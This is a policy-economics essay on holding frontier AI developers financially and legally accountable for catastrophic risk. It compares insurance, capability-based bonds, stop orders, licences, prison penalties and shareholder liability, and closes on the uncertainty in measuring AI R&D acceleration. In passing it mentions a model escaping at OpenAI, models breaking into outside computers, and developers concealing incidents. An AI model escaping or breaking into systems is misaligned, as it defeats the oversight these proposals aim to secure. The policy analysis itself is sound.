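Open-weight models are harder to insure. An insurer can inspect a company that runs a model on its own computers, and raise the premium or withdraw cover if the company becomes careless. Once a developer publishes the weights, the insurer cannot inspect everyone who uses them, and raising the premium cannot undo the release. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make the developer strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe involving the model or a modified version. Trout warns that insurers struggle with claims that arrive years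 after the original decision, as they did with asbestos, because the policyholder may no longer exist. A law could address this by requiring a developer to buy all five years of cover before release, so that the price would reflect the danger of publishing while the developer could still change its mind.

The five-year rule would be much tougher on careless releases than a fine based on revenue or training costs. Even if another company had removed the model's safeguards, victims could claim the whole loss from the frontier developer that published the original weights, as long as the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. The threat of such claims would matter a great deal to Alibaba or Nvidia, but less to a specialist such as MiniMax, which could not pay them without insurance.

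None of this works against a foreign laboratory that has no assets in the country and ignores its insurance rules. The bill exempts companies that host or adapt someone else's model, so the laboratory's victims might have nobody to sue under it. A state could instead require hosting companies to check that a model's developer has valid cover before offering the model to customers. People could still download the weights and run them privately, but an uninsured developer would lose most of its business customers in that state. Under Friedman's scheme, lawmakers would also have to decide whether American developers should pay for a disaster caused by a foreign competitor's model, even though they could not inspect or influence that competitor.

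## The case for bonds sized by a model's capabilities

An assurance bond is money that a company hands over before it does something risky and gets back if no harm follows. It puts the company's own money at stake, whereas compulsory insurance mostly puts the insurer's. A capability-based bond would be sized by what a model can do, so a laboratory with no sales would post as much as Google for an equally dangerous model.

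### From bottle deposits to unknown hazards

A deposit on a glass bottle works the same way, because the customer gets it back by returning the bottle. In the early 1970s the economists Edwin Mills and Robert Solow proposed a larger version for materials that can pollute. A company would pay as if it would dispose of the material in the most harmful way possible, and would get the money back by disposing of it safely.

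Perrings (1989), in *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities*, extended the idea to activities with no track record. Perrings worried about surprises like thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. A company has little reason to look for such harms in advance if it won't have to pay for them. In its simplest form, Perrings's bond is

bond = expected cost of the familiar parts + worst believable cost of the unfamiliar parts.

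The second term doesn't include a probability, because nobody can estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss is $100 million, but Perrings would count the whole $100 billion as long as the authority found such a disaster believable.

The authority would revise the bond as research came in. If it holds $1 billion and interest rates are 5%, the company loses $50 million a year in interest, which the authority keeps and spends on its own research. A $10 million study that persuades the authority to halve the bond would then save the company $25 million a year. If the bond would cost more than the company expects to earn, the company has to wait and study the danger further, so the authority can delay a launch without banning it.

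Perrings also admits that research paid for by the company would tend to understate the danger. The same could happen if a developer's own tests determined the size of its bond.

*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed bonds for activities known or suspected to be damaging. It criticized existing regulation for leading to legal confrontation and intruding into firms' inner workings. Bonds for AI would avoid some of the confrontation but little of the intrusion, since someone would still have to test the models.

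### How a deposit differs from a fine, a premium and a tax

The authority already holds the bond, so it doesn't have to collect anything after an accident. In the earlier bankruptcy example, victims shared the developer's last $20 billion with its suppliers and received $12.5 billion. If $5 billion of that money had been in a bond that only victims could claim, they would have received about $14.2 billion.

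However, a bond doesn't add to a company's wealth, so a developer with $5 billion that posts $2 billion can still lose only $5 billion. The bond affects its incentives mainly by stopping it from spending the money before an accident, which matters for laboratories that quickly spend their cash on training runs. Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion and, without a bond, would spend all of it before an accident. Leaving aside its valuation, it would then have nothing to lose, so in the earlier model of care it would spend nothing on precautions and leave a 10% chance of disaster. With $2 billion locked in a bond, it would spend $69 million on precautions and the chance would fall to 5%.

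Insurance brings in outside money, but a bond avoids the moral hazard of insurance because the developer bears the loss itself. The drawback of a bond is the cost of tying up money. If a laboratory's investors want a 15% return and the bond earns 4%, a $2 billion bond costs the laboratory $220 million a year. That is more than the $120 million to $200 million a year that insurers might charge for $2 billion of cover.

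A tax on training would cost careful and careless developers the same, whereas a careful developer gets its bond back. *Can environmental bonds manage policy-induced risks?* (Smith, 2022) describes a bond that a company forfeits if its activities lead to a specified outcome within a set period. The authority doesn't have to prove fault.

There is reasonable evidence that such requirements work in other industries. In Texas, fairly small bonds pushed many of the worst oil and gas producers out of business. Boyd reviewed American rules that make polluters show they can pay, and found that the rules have significantly strengthened deterrence, enforcement and cost recovery, though they need improvement.

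### Cover for each rocket launch

American launch law bases a financial requirement on the hazard of each launch, without considering the company's sales. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a "maximum probable loss" for each licensed launch. For harm to outsiders, it counts any loss with at least a one in ten million chance, according to the regulations on eCFR, *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*. The operator must then show that it could pay the maximum probable loss.

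The FAA (2021) described to Congress a method in which analysts used the population density of the areas at risk to estimate how many people falling debris would kill or injure. They added casualties from fires and collapsed buildings, valued each casualty at $3 million, and then estimated property damage. Forty casualties would therefore have come to $120 million before property damage.

The required cover can change greatly for a single company. Business Insurance's *SpaceX insurance skyrockets* reports that SpaceX needed $198 million of cover for an early test flight of its Starship rocket, up from an initial $100 million. For the ninth flight of the full rocket, the company needed $500 million. Wccftech's *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval* reports that the hazard area for that flight stretched 1,600 nautical miles, up from 885 for the previous flight.

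Most operators buy insurance, but the government also accepts money in escrow or reserves the operator has set aside, according to the FAA's *Financial Responsibility*. An operator that uses either has in effect posted a bond. For an orbital launch, the requirement usually ends about 30 days after the rocket releases its payload, when most of the danger to people on the ground has passed.

The law limits the cover for outsiders to $500 million, or less if insurers won't sell that much at a reasonable price. Beyond that, the government may pay up to $1.5 billion in claims, adjusted for inflation since 1989. SpARC, an industry advisory committee, has recommended counting only losses with at least a one-in-a-million chance of happening, which would usually reduce the cover by leaving out the rarest accidents.

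For AI, the limit would matter much more than the formula. In the earlier model, even a firm that takes proper care has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. That probability is 10,000 times the launch threshold, so the maximum probable loss would be the full $100 billion, and a $500 million limit would cut the cover to 0.5% of that loss. The FAA can calculate where debris will fall, but nobody has a comparable method for an escaped model.

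### Coal mines and promises without collateral

American coal companies must restore the land they mine and guarantee in advance that they can pay for the work. The size of the guarantee depends on the cost of restoring the land, not on how much coal the company sells. *Coal Mine Reclamation*, a 2018 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, counted $10.2 billion in guarantees.

Some of these guarantees were "self-bonds", in which a company promises to pay but sets no money aside. The government allowed them for companies that looked financially sound. According to EHS Daily Advisor, a company could qualify with a net worth of $10 million, for example, and could self-bond for up to 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States.

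Between August 2015 and April 2016, the three largest American coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, filed for bankruptcy. *Now is the time to end self bonding*, a report by the campaign group WORC, put their combined self-bonds at $2.3 billion. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* put the national total at $3.86 billion, so the three probably accounted for more than half.

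The $2.3 billion was the amount at risk, not what the public lost, because a bankrupt company can reorganise and keep restoring its mines. But the guarantees had become doubtful just when the public might have needed them. The audit agency suggested that Congress consider ending self-bonding.

A deposit that is too small causes a similar problem. Some coal companies promised to pay benefits to miners with black lung disease, and posted collateral in case they could not. Alpha, James River Coal and Patriot Coal had posted $27.4 million in total before they went bankrupt. That was about 3% of the amount in the headline of The Columbian's article, *Coal company bankruptcies shifted 865m in liabilities to taxpayers*.

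Self-bonding would be even riskier for AI than for coal. Coal companies failed mainly because their business declined, but an AI developer could fail because of the accident its bond was meant to cover. A laboratory with $8 billion in cash would easily pass the coal industry's wealth test and could self-bond for $2 billion, then spend the cash on chips. The law should require cash, government securities or a bank's guarantee, and not accept the developer's own shares.

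### What others have proposed for AI

Nobody appears to have published a detailed schedule that sets deposits for frontier developers according to their models' capabilities, but several proposals contain parts of one.

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) comes closest to setting the amount by a model's capabilities. It recommends compulsory liability insurance for developers that release model weights, priced according to the model's biological capabilities. A model with no such capabilities would cost less to insure. Unlike a bond, the premium would not be returned to the developer.

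AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a different kind of bond, the "catastrophe bond". Investors put money into a separate fund and the developer pays them interest. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose their money. The proposal assumes investors would expect to lose 2% a year and want 10 to 14% in return. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. Safer developers would pay less, and a government could make the cover a condition of a licence.

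As with insurance, other people's money is at stake, so a developer's incentive to take care would depend on how closely the interest rate followed its safety record. Investors might also be wary of the bonds because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares too.

Two other proposals use deposits for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), a company that deploys an agent posts a bond and loses it if the agent causes verified harm. If the agent stays within its authorised limits, the company can lose no more than the bond. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) sets out rules for holding payments and collateral while an agent does a job. Both are useful when a purchase or software task goes wrong, but neither addresses the risks of training a frontier model.

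### An illustrative AI bond

The following scheme is hypothetical. Officials estimate the worst plausible loss from a developer's most capable model, as Perrings suggests, but require a bond of only a tenth of that amount, up to $5 billion. The developer keeps the interest on the bond. The last column assumes that tying up the money costs the developer 11% a year.

| Tier | What the model can do | Worst believable loss | Bond | When the developer posts it | Yearly cost |
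|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help skilled attackers work faster | $500 million | $50 million | Before sale or release of the weights | $5.5 million |
| 2 | Let untrained people carry out serious attacks | $5 billion | $500 million | Before staff use the model | $55 million |
| 3 | Cause a disaster with little human help | $100 billion | $5 billion | Before training | $550 million |

A developer forfeits 10% of the bond if its model breaks into outside computers or if someone steals the weights, even if nobody is harmed. If the model causes harm, victims can claim the rest. Two years after the developer stops using the model and destroys the weights, it gets back whatever remains.

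Officials can't test a model before it exists, so they would have to base the tier 3 bond on the developer's plans and its previous models. If later tests put the model in tier 2, the developer would get $4.5 billion back.

The amounts do not depend on sales, but they affect developers very differently.

| Developer | $500 million bond | $5 billion bond | Maximum EU fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | 6% of money raised | 63% of money raised | About $17 million |
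| Anthropic | 3 days of sales | 27 days of sales | About $1.5 billion |
| Reflection AI | 11% of money raised | More than all the money raised | About $17 million |

The tier 2 bond would work well in SSI's case. It is about thirty times the European fine, and SSI would have to post it even if it never released a product. The tier 3 bond would leave SSI with only about $3 billion, less than Anthropic pays SpaceX for three months of computing. SSI would have to find new investors or wait. Either would be sensible if its model could cause a disaster, but very wasteful if officials had overestimated the model.

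Anthropic could probably raise $5 billion, and the bond would cost it about 0.8% of its annualised third-quarter 2026 sales each year. A large disaster could already cost it far more than $5 billion, so the full bond would add little to its incentive to avoid one. The 10% forfeiture would matter more because it applies to near misses. If an escape like the one at OpenAI in July involved a tier 3 model, any developer responsible would lose $500 million without anyone having to calculate the damage.

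For Reflection, which publishes its model weights, a $500 million bond would equal just over three months of payments under its main computing contract. Posting the bond would be expensive but possible, and deciding when Reflection should get the money back would be harder.

### Tied-up capital, disputed causes and a tempted regulator

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) compares environmental bonds with the deposits an employer might demand from workers to stop them shirking. It identifies three obstacles, all of which would also hinder the AI scheme: firms' lack of ready money, moral hazard and legal restrictions.

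A bank or a specialist insurer could help a developer short of cash by guaranteeing the bond for a fee, as in Texas. But a guarantor would probably require collateral from a laboratory with no income, so much of the laboratory's money would still be tied up. A profitable technology group could get the same guarantee with much less collateral. An investor such as Nvidia might post the bond for SSI instead, and would then have a good reason to inspect SSI's safety work.

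Moral hazard affects both sides. A developer could hide an incident to keep its money. With a $5 billion bond, reporting an escape costs the developer $500 million. If the penalty is the same when the authorities discover the escape, a developer with a 5% chance of being caught expects to lose only $25 million by staying silent.

A better rule would take 2% of the bond for an incident that the developer reports within 72 hours, and 50% for one that it conceals. With a $5 billion bond, reporting an incident would cost $100 million, and being caught concealing it would cost $2.5 billion. Reporting would therefore be cheaper on average if the chance of discovery were above 4%. Protecting employees who report incidents would help keep the chance above 4%.

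A regulator could be tempted to profit from the bonds it holds, much as an employer that holds a worker's deposit gains by accusing the worker of shirking. Under Perrings's original plan, interest on the bonds would fund research, so the authority would raise more money by demanding larger bonds and holding them longer. A $5 billion bond at 4% interest would bring in $200 million a year. Letting the developer keep the interest removes that incentive, but the regulator could still gain from forfeitures. To prevent this, the law could send forfeited money to victims or the treasury, let a court decide disputes, and return each bond automatically unless the regulator files a claim by a fixed date.

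A regulator could also be too lenient, hesitating to take $2.5 billion from a developer that employs thousands of people or supplies the government. Fixed percentages limit this kind of favouritism, but they also make it harder to excuse an honest mistake.

Disputes about cause would be harder to avoid. Smith's bond doesn't require proof of fault, but someone must still show that the company's activity led to the harm. If an attacker used one model to find a weakness, another to write the code and a third to translate the ransom note, each developer could blame the others. Making a company forfeit part of its bond when a model escapes or is stolen would avoid much of this dispute, because investigators would need to establish only what happened to that model. Victims claiming the rest of the bond would still have to trace their losses to that model.

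American courts might also object to taking $100 million for an incident that hurt nobody. The Constitution prohibits excessive fines, and a developer could argue that the forfeiture counts as a fine. Lawmakers would have a stronger case if they could show that the amount reflected the danger the incident revealed.

### When an open-weight developer gets its money back

Under the illustrative scheme, a developer gets its bond back after destroying the model's weights. A developer that has published the weights can't meet that condition or do much to prevent later harm, so the bond has to influence the developer before it publishes.

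If the government returned the bond after a fixed period, such as the five years of liability in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, the money might be gone before some victims sued. The bill gives victims six years to sue after they discover an injury, or should have discovered it, so someone harmed in the fifth year could sue in the eleventh or even later.

Holding the bond longer raises the developer's cost, but less than proportionally. With the same 15% and 4% rates, tying up $500 million for five years costs the developer about $184 million in today's money. Eleven years costs $288 million, and never returning the bond costs $367 million. A very long bond is almost a tax on publication for a start-up, because its investors value money they will receive in eleven years so little that a refund that late hardly changes the decision to publish.

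Another option is to return the bond once the model no longer adds much danger. Improvements in defences are a better test of this than the release of other free models that are equally capable. Under the second test, one developer would get its money back because another had released something dangerous, and developers might even welcome such releases. If a model's main danger is that it can find weaknesses in widely used software, the government could return part of the bond each year as companies repair those weaknesses, and the rest after the period for claims has ended.

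This doesn't work as well for a model that helps people make biological weapons. A vaccine might protect against one disease, but the same weights could help someone make another, and users could improve the model with tools that didn't exist when the developer published it. The government would therefore have no clearly safe date to return the whole bond. If it considered the danger serious, it could keep the money permanently, but it would be charging developers for permission to publish. Even $5 billion would also cover only a small part of the cost of a pandemic.

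## The case for stop orders, licences and personal liability

Fines, premiums and bonds charge developers for risk but let them decide whether to go ahead. For very large harms, that may not be enough. No developer could pay for a $16 trillion disaster, and even the largest bond in the previous section would hold only $5 billion. Supporters of direct control argue that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model, or require developers to get approval before releasing a model. These powers don't depend on revenue, because officials can order a laboratory with no sales to switch off a model just as they can order Google to.

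### When rules work better than lawsuits

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares making firms pay after an accident with making them follow safety rules beforehand. The choice depends on whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether a firm could pay for all the harm, whether its victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Frontier AI firms may be unable to pay for the worst accidents they could cause, which clearly favours regulation. In the earlier example, a firm with $5 billion in assets takes so little care that the chance of a $100 billion accident is 2%, twenty times what it would be with proper care.

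The chance that a firm will escape a lawsuit also favours regulation. Shavell explains that this often happens when harm is spread over many people, takes years to appear or is hard to trace. All three could apply to AI, especially if an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, so the developer has no record. Suppose victims have a 40% chance of holding the developer liable. A firm that could pay the full $100 billion would then spend $369 million on care instead of $461 million. The firm with $5 billion would spend only $69 million, and its risk would rise from 2% to 5%.

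Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for victims to sue AI developers. That could raise the 40%, but it wouldn't give a developer more money to pay victims.

Firms usually know their own work better than officials do, which favours liability. A frontier developer knows how it trained a model, what its tests found and what each safeguard would cost. But Shavell makes an exception for risks that firms don't learn about in the course of business. If understanding a danger takes expensive research or special expertise, a government may have more reason to pay for that work than any single firm. With biological weapons, for example, a developer can see what its model tells a novice, but government scientists with access to secret intelligence may know better what the novice would still need to make a weapon.

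The developer's knowledge of its model is a good reason to let it design the safeguards, but a weaker reason to let it decide whether to proceed, since the developer also gains the most from going ahead. Officials can learn much of what they need to know by testing the model themselves.

In most industries, lawsuits are cheaper to administer than inspections, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors must visit safe firms too. But frontier AI has few firms to inspect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. A team of 200 evaluators, at $500,000 each per year, would cost $100 million a year, which would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

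Delay costs much more than salaries. If a new model would add 20% to Anthropic's sales, and half of the added sales would be profit, each week of delay would cost the company about $130 million at its third-quarter sales rate. A four-week review of one model would cost more than the whole team would over five years.

Shavell recommends combining rules with liability in many cases. Rules make firms with few assets take some care, and liability gives richer firms a reason to guard against dangers that officials overlooked.

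### Stopping a model under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary finding. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can act first if the danger is too close. The order lasts at most 45 days.
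2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. After a full written finding, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it by making a new finding each time.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it, and the court can do so only if the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

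An order can be partial, for example letting selected customers keep using a model, or letting a developer run the model on its own computers but not publish the weights. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions and any later model trained largely on the original's outputs, so a developer can't evade it by renaming the model.

The power is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material, and an imminent one as "present or impending". Officials would therefore have to show that such a risk exists or soon will, but arguably not that a disaster is near.

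The Secretary may not know when to use this power against a laboratory without sales. Outside assessors must alert the Secretary within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk, but only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years have to hire them. If Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had trained a model above the threshold, the Secretary could stop it regardless of its revenue, but SSI would not have to undergo the audits or provide the regular risk summaries required of larger developers. It would still have to report a critical incident, but that report might come too late.

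### Licences and other powers

Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the agency does nothing, a model that needs a licence stays off the market, whereas one subject only to a stop order stays available. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models before the politics changed.

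A licence for releases would not cover a model that SSI only used internally. The SAFE AI Act draft would cover it, because government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of its research. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use this to ban fully automated AI research.

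The draft's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If the compute used to train leading models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will have grown elevenfold by then. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

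The revised FRONTIER Act also lets the government block dangerous models, but it is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Two other proposals include similar powers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators in September wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state laws.

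Article 93 of the EU AI Act already lets the European Commission ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a provider that refuses faces only the ordinary Article 101 fine, so a laboratory with no turnover would owe at most €15 million for keeping a dangerous model on the market.

### Why prison comes last

Under the July FRONTIER text, a developer that ignores an emergency order could owe up to $10 million a day. Over 45 days that would come to $450 million, or almost 6% of the money SSI has raised. The fine would be a minor expense for Anthropic, because a model that brought in half the company's sales would earn about $93 million a day, more than nine times the fine.

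The bill therefore adds court orders and criminal penalties to the fine. Once the Attorney General shows that someone has broken an order or is about to, a court must order them to comply. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, could face up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 sets the same maximum for an executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

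Polinsky and Shavell explain why economists usually want governments to use fines first. A fine moves money from one party to another at little cost, whereas prison costs the state money and deprives society of the prisoner's work. Prison makes sense when the offender can't pay a fine large enough to deter the offence. Suppose that defying an order raises the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point, and officials catch half of such violations. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the fine should be $2 billion. A laboratory with $1 billion could not pay it, and neither could most founders.

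Personal penalties also affect people who would lose little if their company failed. An executive who owns 2% of a $25 billion laboratory would gain $5 million if a forbidden release raised its value by 1%. Even a certain fine of $1 million would not outweigh that gain, but several years in prison probably would. The threat of prison might also work on an overconfident founder, because the sentence would be for disobeying the order, whether or not the model was dangerous.

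Prison is better suited to enforcing a stop order than a general duty to be careful, because the order specifies exactly what has to stop. Engineers who feared prison for an honest mistake might leave safety work or avoid writing down what they found. Limiting the penalty to wilful violations reduces that danger, although prosecutors may struggle to prove what each person in a large company knew.

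### Making shareholders and lenders pay

The law could also make a developer's shareholders liable for the harm it causes. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed this kind of liability for corporations in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). Shareholders normally lose only what they invested. That may be fair to a bank, which can charge a risky company more interest, but accident victims had no chance to negotiate. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal, shareholders would cover any damages the company couldn't pay, each in proportion to their holding.

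In the earlier example of a developer with $5 billion, $95 billion of the harm remains unpaid. An investor who put $5 billion into a laboratory worth $32 billion would own about 16% of it and owe about $15 billion of that. If all the shareholders could pay, they would bear the full cost of an accident, so they would spend the full $461 million on care and the risk would fall from 2% to 0.1%. A technology group would also gain much less by moving its riskiest work into a small subsidiary, because the group would be liable as the subsidiary's shareholder.

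Joseph Grundfest objected in 1992 that shares would end up with investors whom victims could not easily sue, such as foreign funds. Another problem is that AI laboratories often pay staff partly in shares, so an engineer with 0.01% of the company would owe $9.5 million after the accident. Lawmakers could limit the rule to shareholders with more than, say, 5%, who have more influence over safety and are easier to find.

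Making lenders liable can backfire, as Rohan Pitchford showed in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995). A lender that might have to compensate victims charges more for its loan. The borrowing company's owners pay the higher charge only if there is no accident, since an accident would bankrupt the company. Avoiding an accident is then worth less to them, so they take less care.

For example, a laboratory borrows $4 billion. If it avoids an accident, it will be worth $10 billion before repaying the loan. An accident would leave nothing for the owners or the lender. The lender breaks even on average but can't see what precautions the laboratory takes. The table uses the same formula for risk as before.

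| Lender's liability to victims | Repayment if no accident | Left for the owners | Spending on care | Risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.07 billion | $5.93 billion | $178 million | 1.7% |
| $80 billion | $6.4 billion | $3.6 billion | $128 million | 2.8% |

At $100 billion, no repayment would let the lender break even, so it would refuse the loan. That would prevent the accident, but also any benefit from the model. Pitchford concludes that lenders should be only partly liable. This result assumes that the lender cannot observe how much care the laboratory takes. A lender that could inspect a laboratory's safety work and make the loan conditional on it might improve that work, much as a well-informed insurer would.

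### The cost of mistakes and delay

A mistaken stop order could be expensive. Suspending a model responsible for half of Anthropic's sales for 45 days would cost the company about $4.2 billion in sales. If all of that were a cost to society, the order would have to cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than 4.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. The actual cost to society would be lower, since many customers could switch to a competitor and Anthropic would need less computing power. Even so, officials shouldn't issue such orders on a vague suspicion.

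Licences are more likely to cause delay. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a rule requiring tests before release will work only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. An understaffed agency would have to hold up safe models or approve ones it had barely checked. The institute suggests that because there are so few laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

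Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which favours independent verifiers, says AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can, according to Capitol Releases. This is a good argument against writing detailed technical standards into a statute. It is less persuasive against emergency powers, which let officials respond to a danger that lawmakers did not foresee.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

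In October 2026, *Politico* published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to stop a model. The debate that followed was mainly about how much power officials should have.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that could justify a stop | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | About the same |
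| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Court's approach | Overturns a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | Decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators |
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence from Commerce | Can certify themselves |

The FRONTIER bill has nearly the same damage threshold as Anthropic's draft, which TechSpot mocks for apparently tolerating $999 million in damage. Both would also prevent other federal agencies from stopping a model on these grounds. The important difference is that a FRONTIER order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, while under Anthropic's draft the model would presumably stay available until a judge ruled.

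*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft would bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that a judge deciding whether to issue a stop order would have to consider the harm it would do to the developer, users and the public, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, expects that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

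According to TechSpot, an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represents the framework the company has promoted since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

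Anthropic has reason to fear misuse of these powers. Hashim describes it as a company targeted by a "capricious" executive branch, and a government could use a stop order to punish a developer it disliked. As safeguards, the FRONTIER text requires the Secretary to notify Congress within three days and to publish final orders. But the Secretary both issues a provisional order and decides the developer's appeal, and courts can hear only constitutional claims until there is a final order.

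A judge would be a better check on political misuse, but waiting for a ruling could be disastrous if a model had escaped or a developer was about to publish its weights. A reasonable compromise would let the Secretary stop a model immediately, with the order expiring after 14 days unless a judge confirmed it. Federal courts already use a similar limit for temporary restraining orders issued without notice. In the earlier example, a mistaken order would then cost Anthropic about $1.3 billion in sales instead of $4.2 billion.

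### Orders that arrive too late

A stop order can't recall published weights. The FRONTIER text binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them, so a stranger who downloaded the model before the order could keep using it.

Officials would therefore have to act before publication, but the bill gives them little warning. A developer can publish its transparency report at the same time as the model, so the Secretary might first hear about a dangerous open-weight model on the day thousands of people download it. Requiring developers to give 30 days' notice before publishing weights would help a great deal. A licence would go further, because the developer could not legally publish until officials approved.

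Foreign laboratories could ignore either rule, and many specialist laboratories have few American assets to seize. The United States could arrest their executives if they visited, or bar American cloud companies from hosting their models, but neither step would stop people from running private copies.

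## Can the risk be measured, and what happens to new entrants?

Revenue is a poor guide to danger. Capability is a better one, but nobody can measure it nearly as accurately as auditors can measure revenue, which they can do to within a few per cent. Premiums, capability-based bonds and stop orders all depend on an estimate of what a model can do. Premiums and bonds are also hardest on young companies with little cash, which lawmakers hoped to spare with revenue thresholds.

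### Two readings of one company's data

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

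METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, read the private version, which expressed less certainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

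The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main benchmark gave 1.9. According to Brinsa, other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. If a law required a bond once acceleration reached two, whether a company had to post one would depend largely on which assumption an official preferred.

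It would also depend on what the official chose to measure. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra argues that this is compatible with overall progress only doubling, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in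 an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

METR had found weaker evidence behind an earlier report. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared later. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". A third review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's own document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. A regulator that sets a $5 billion bond should not have to rely on a company's goodwill in this way.

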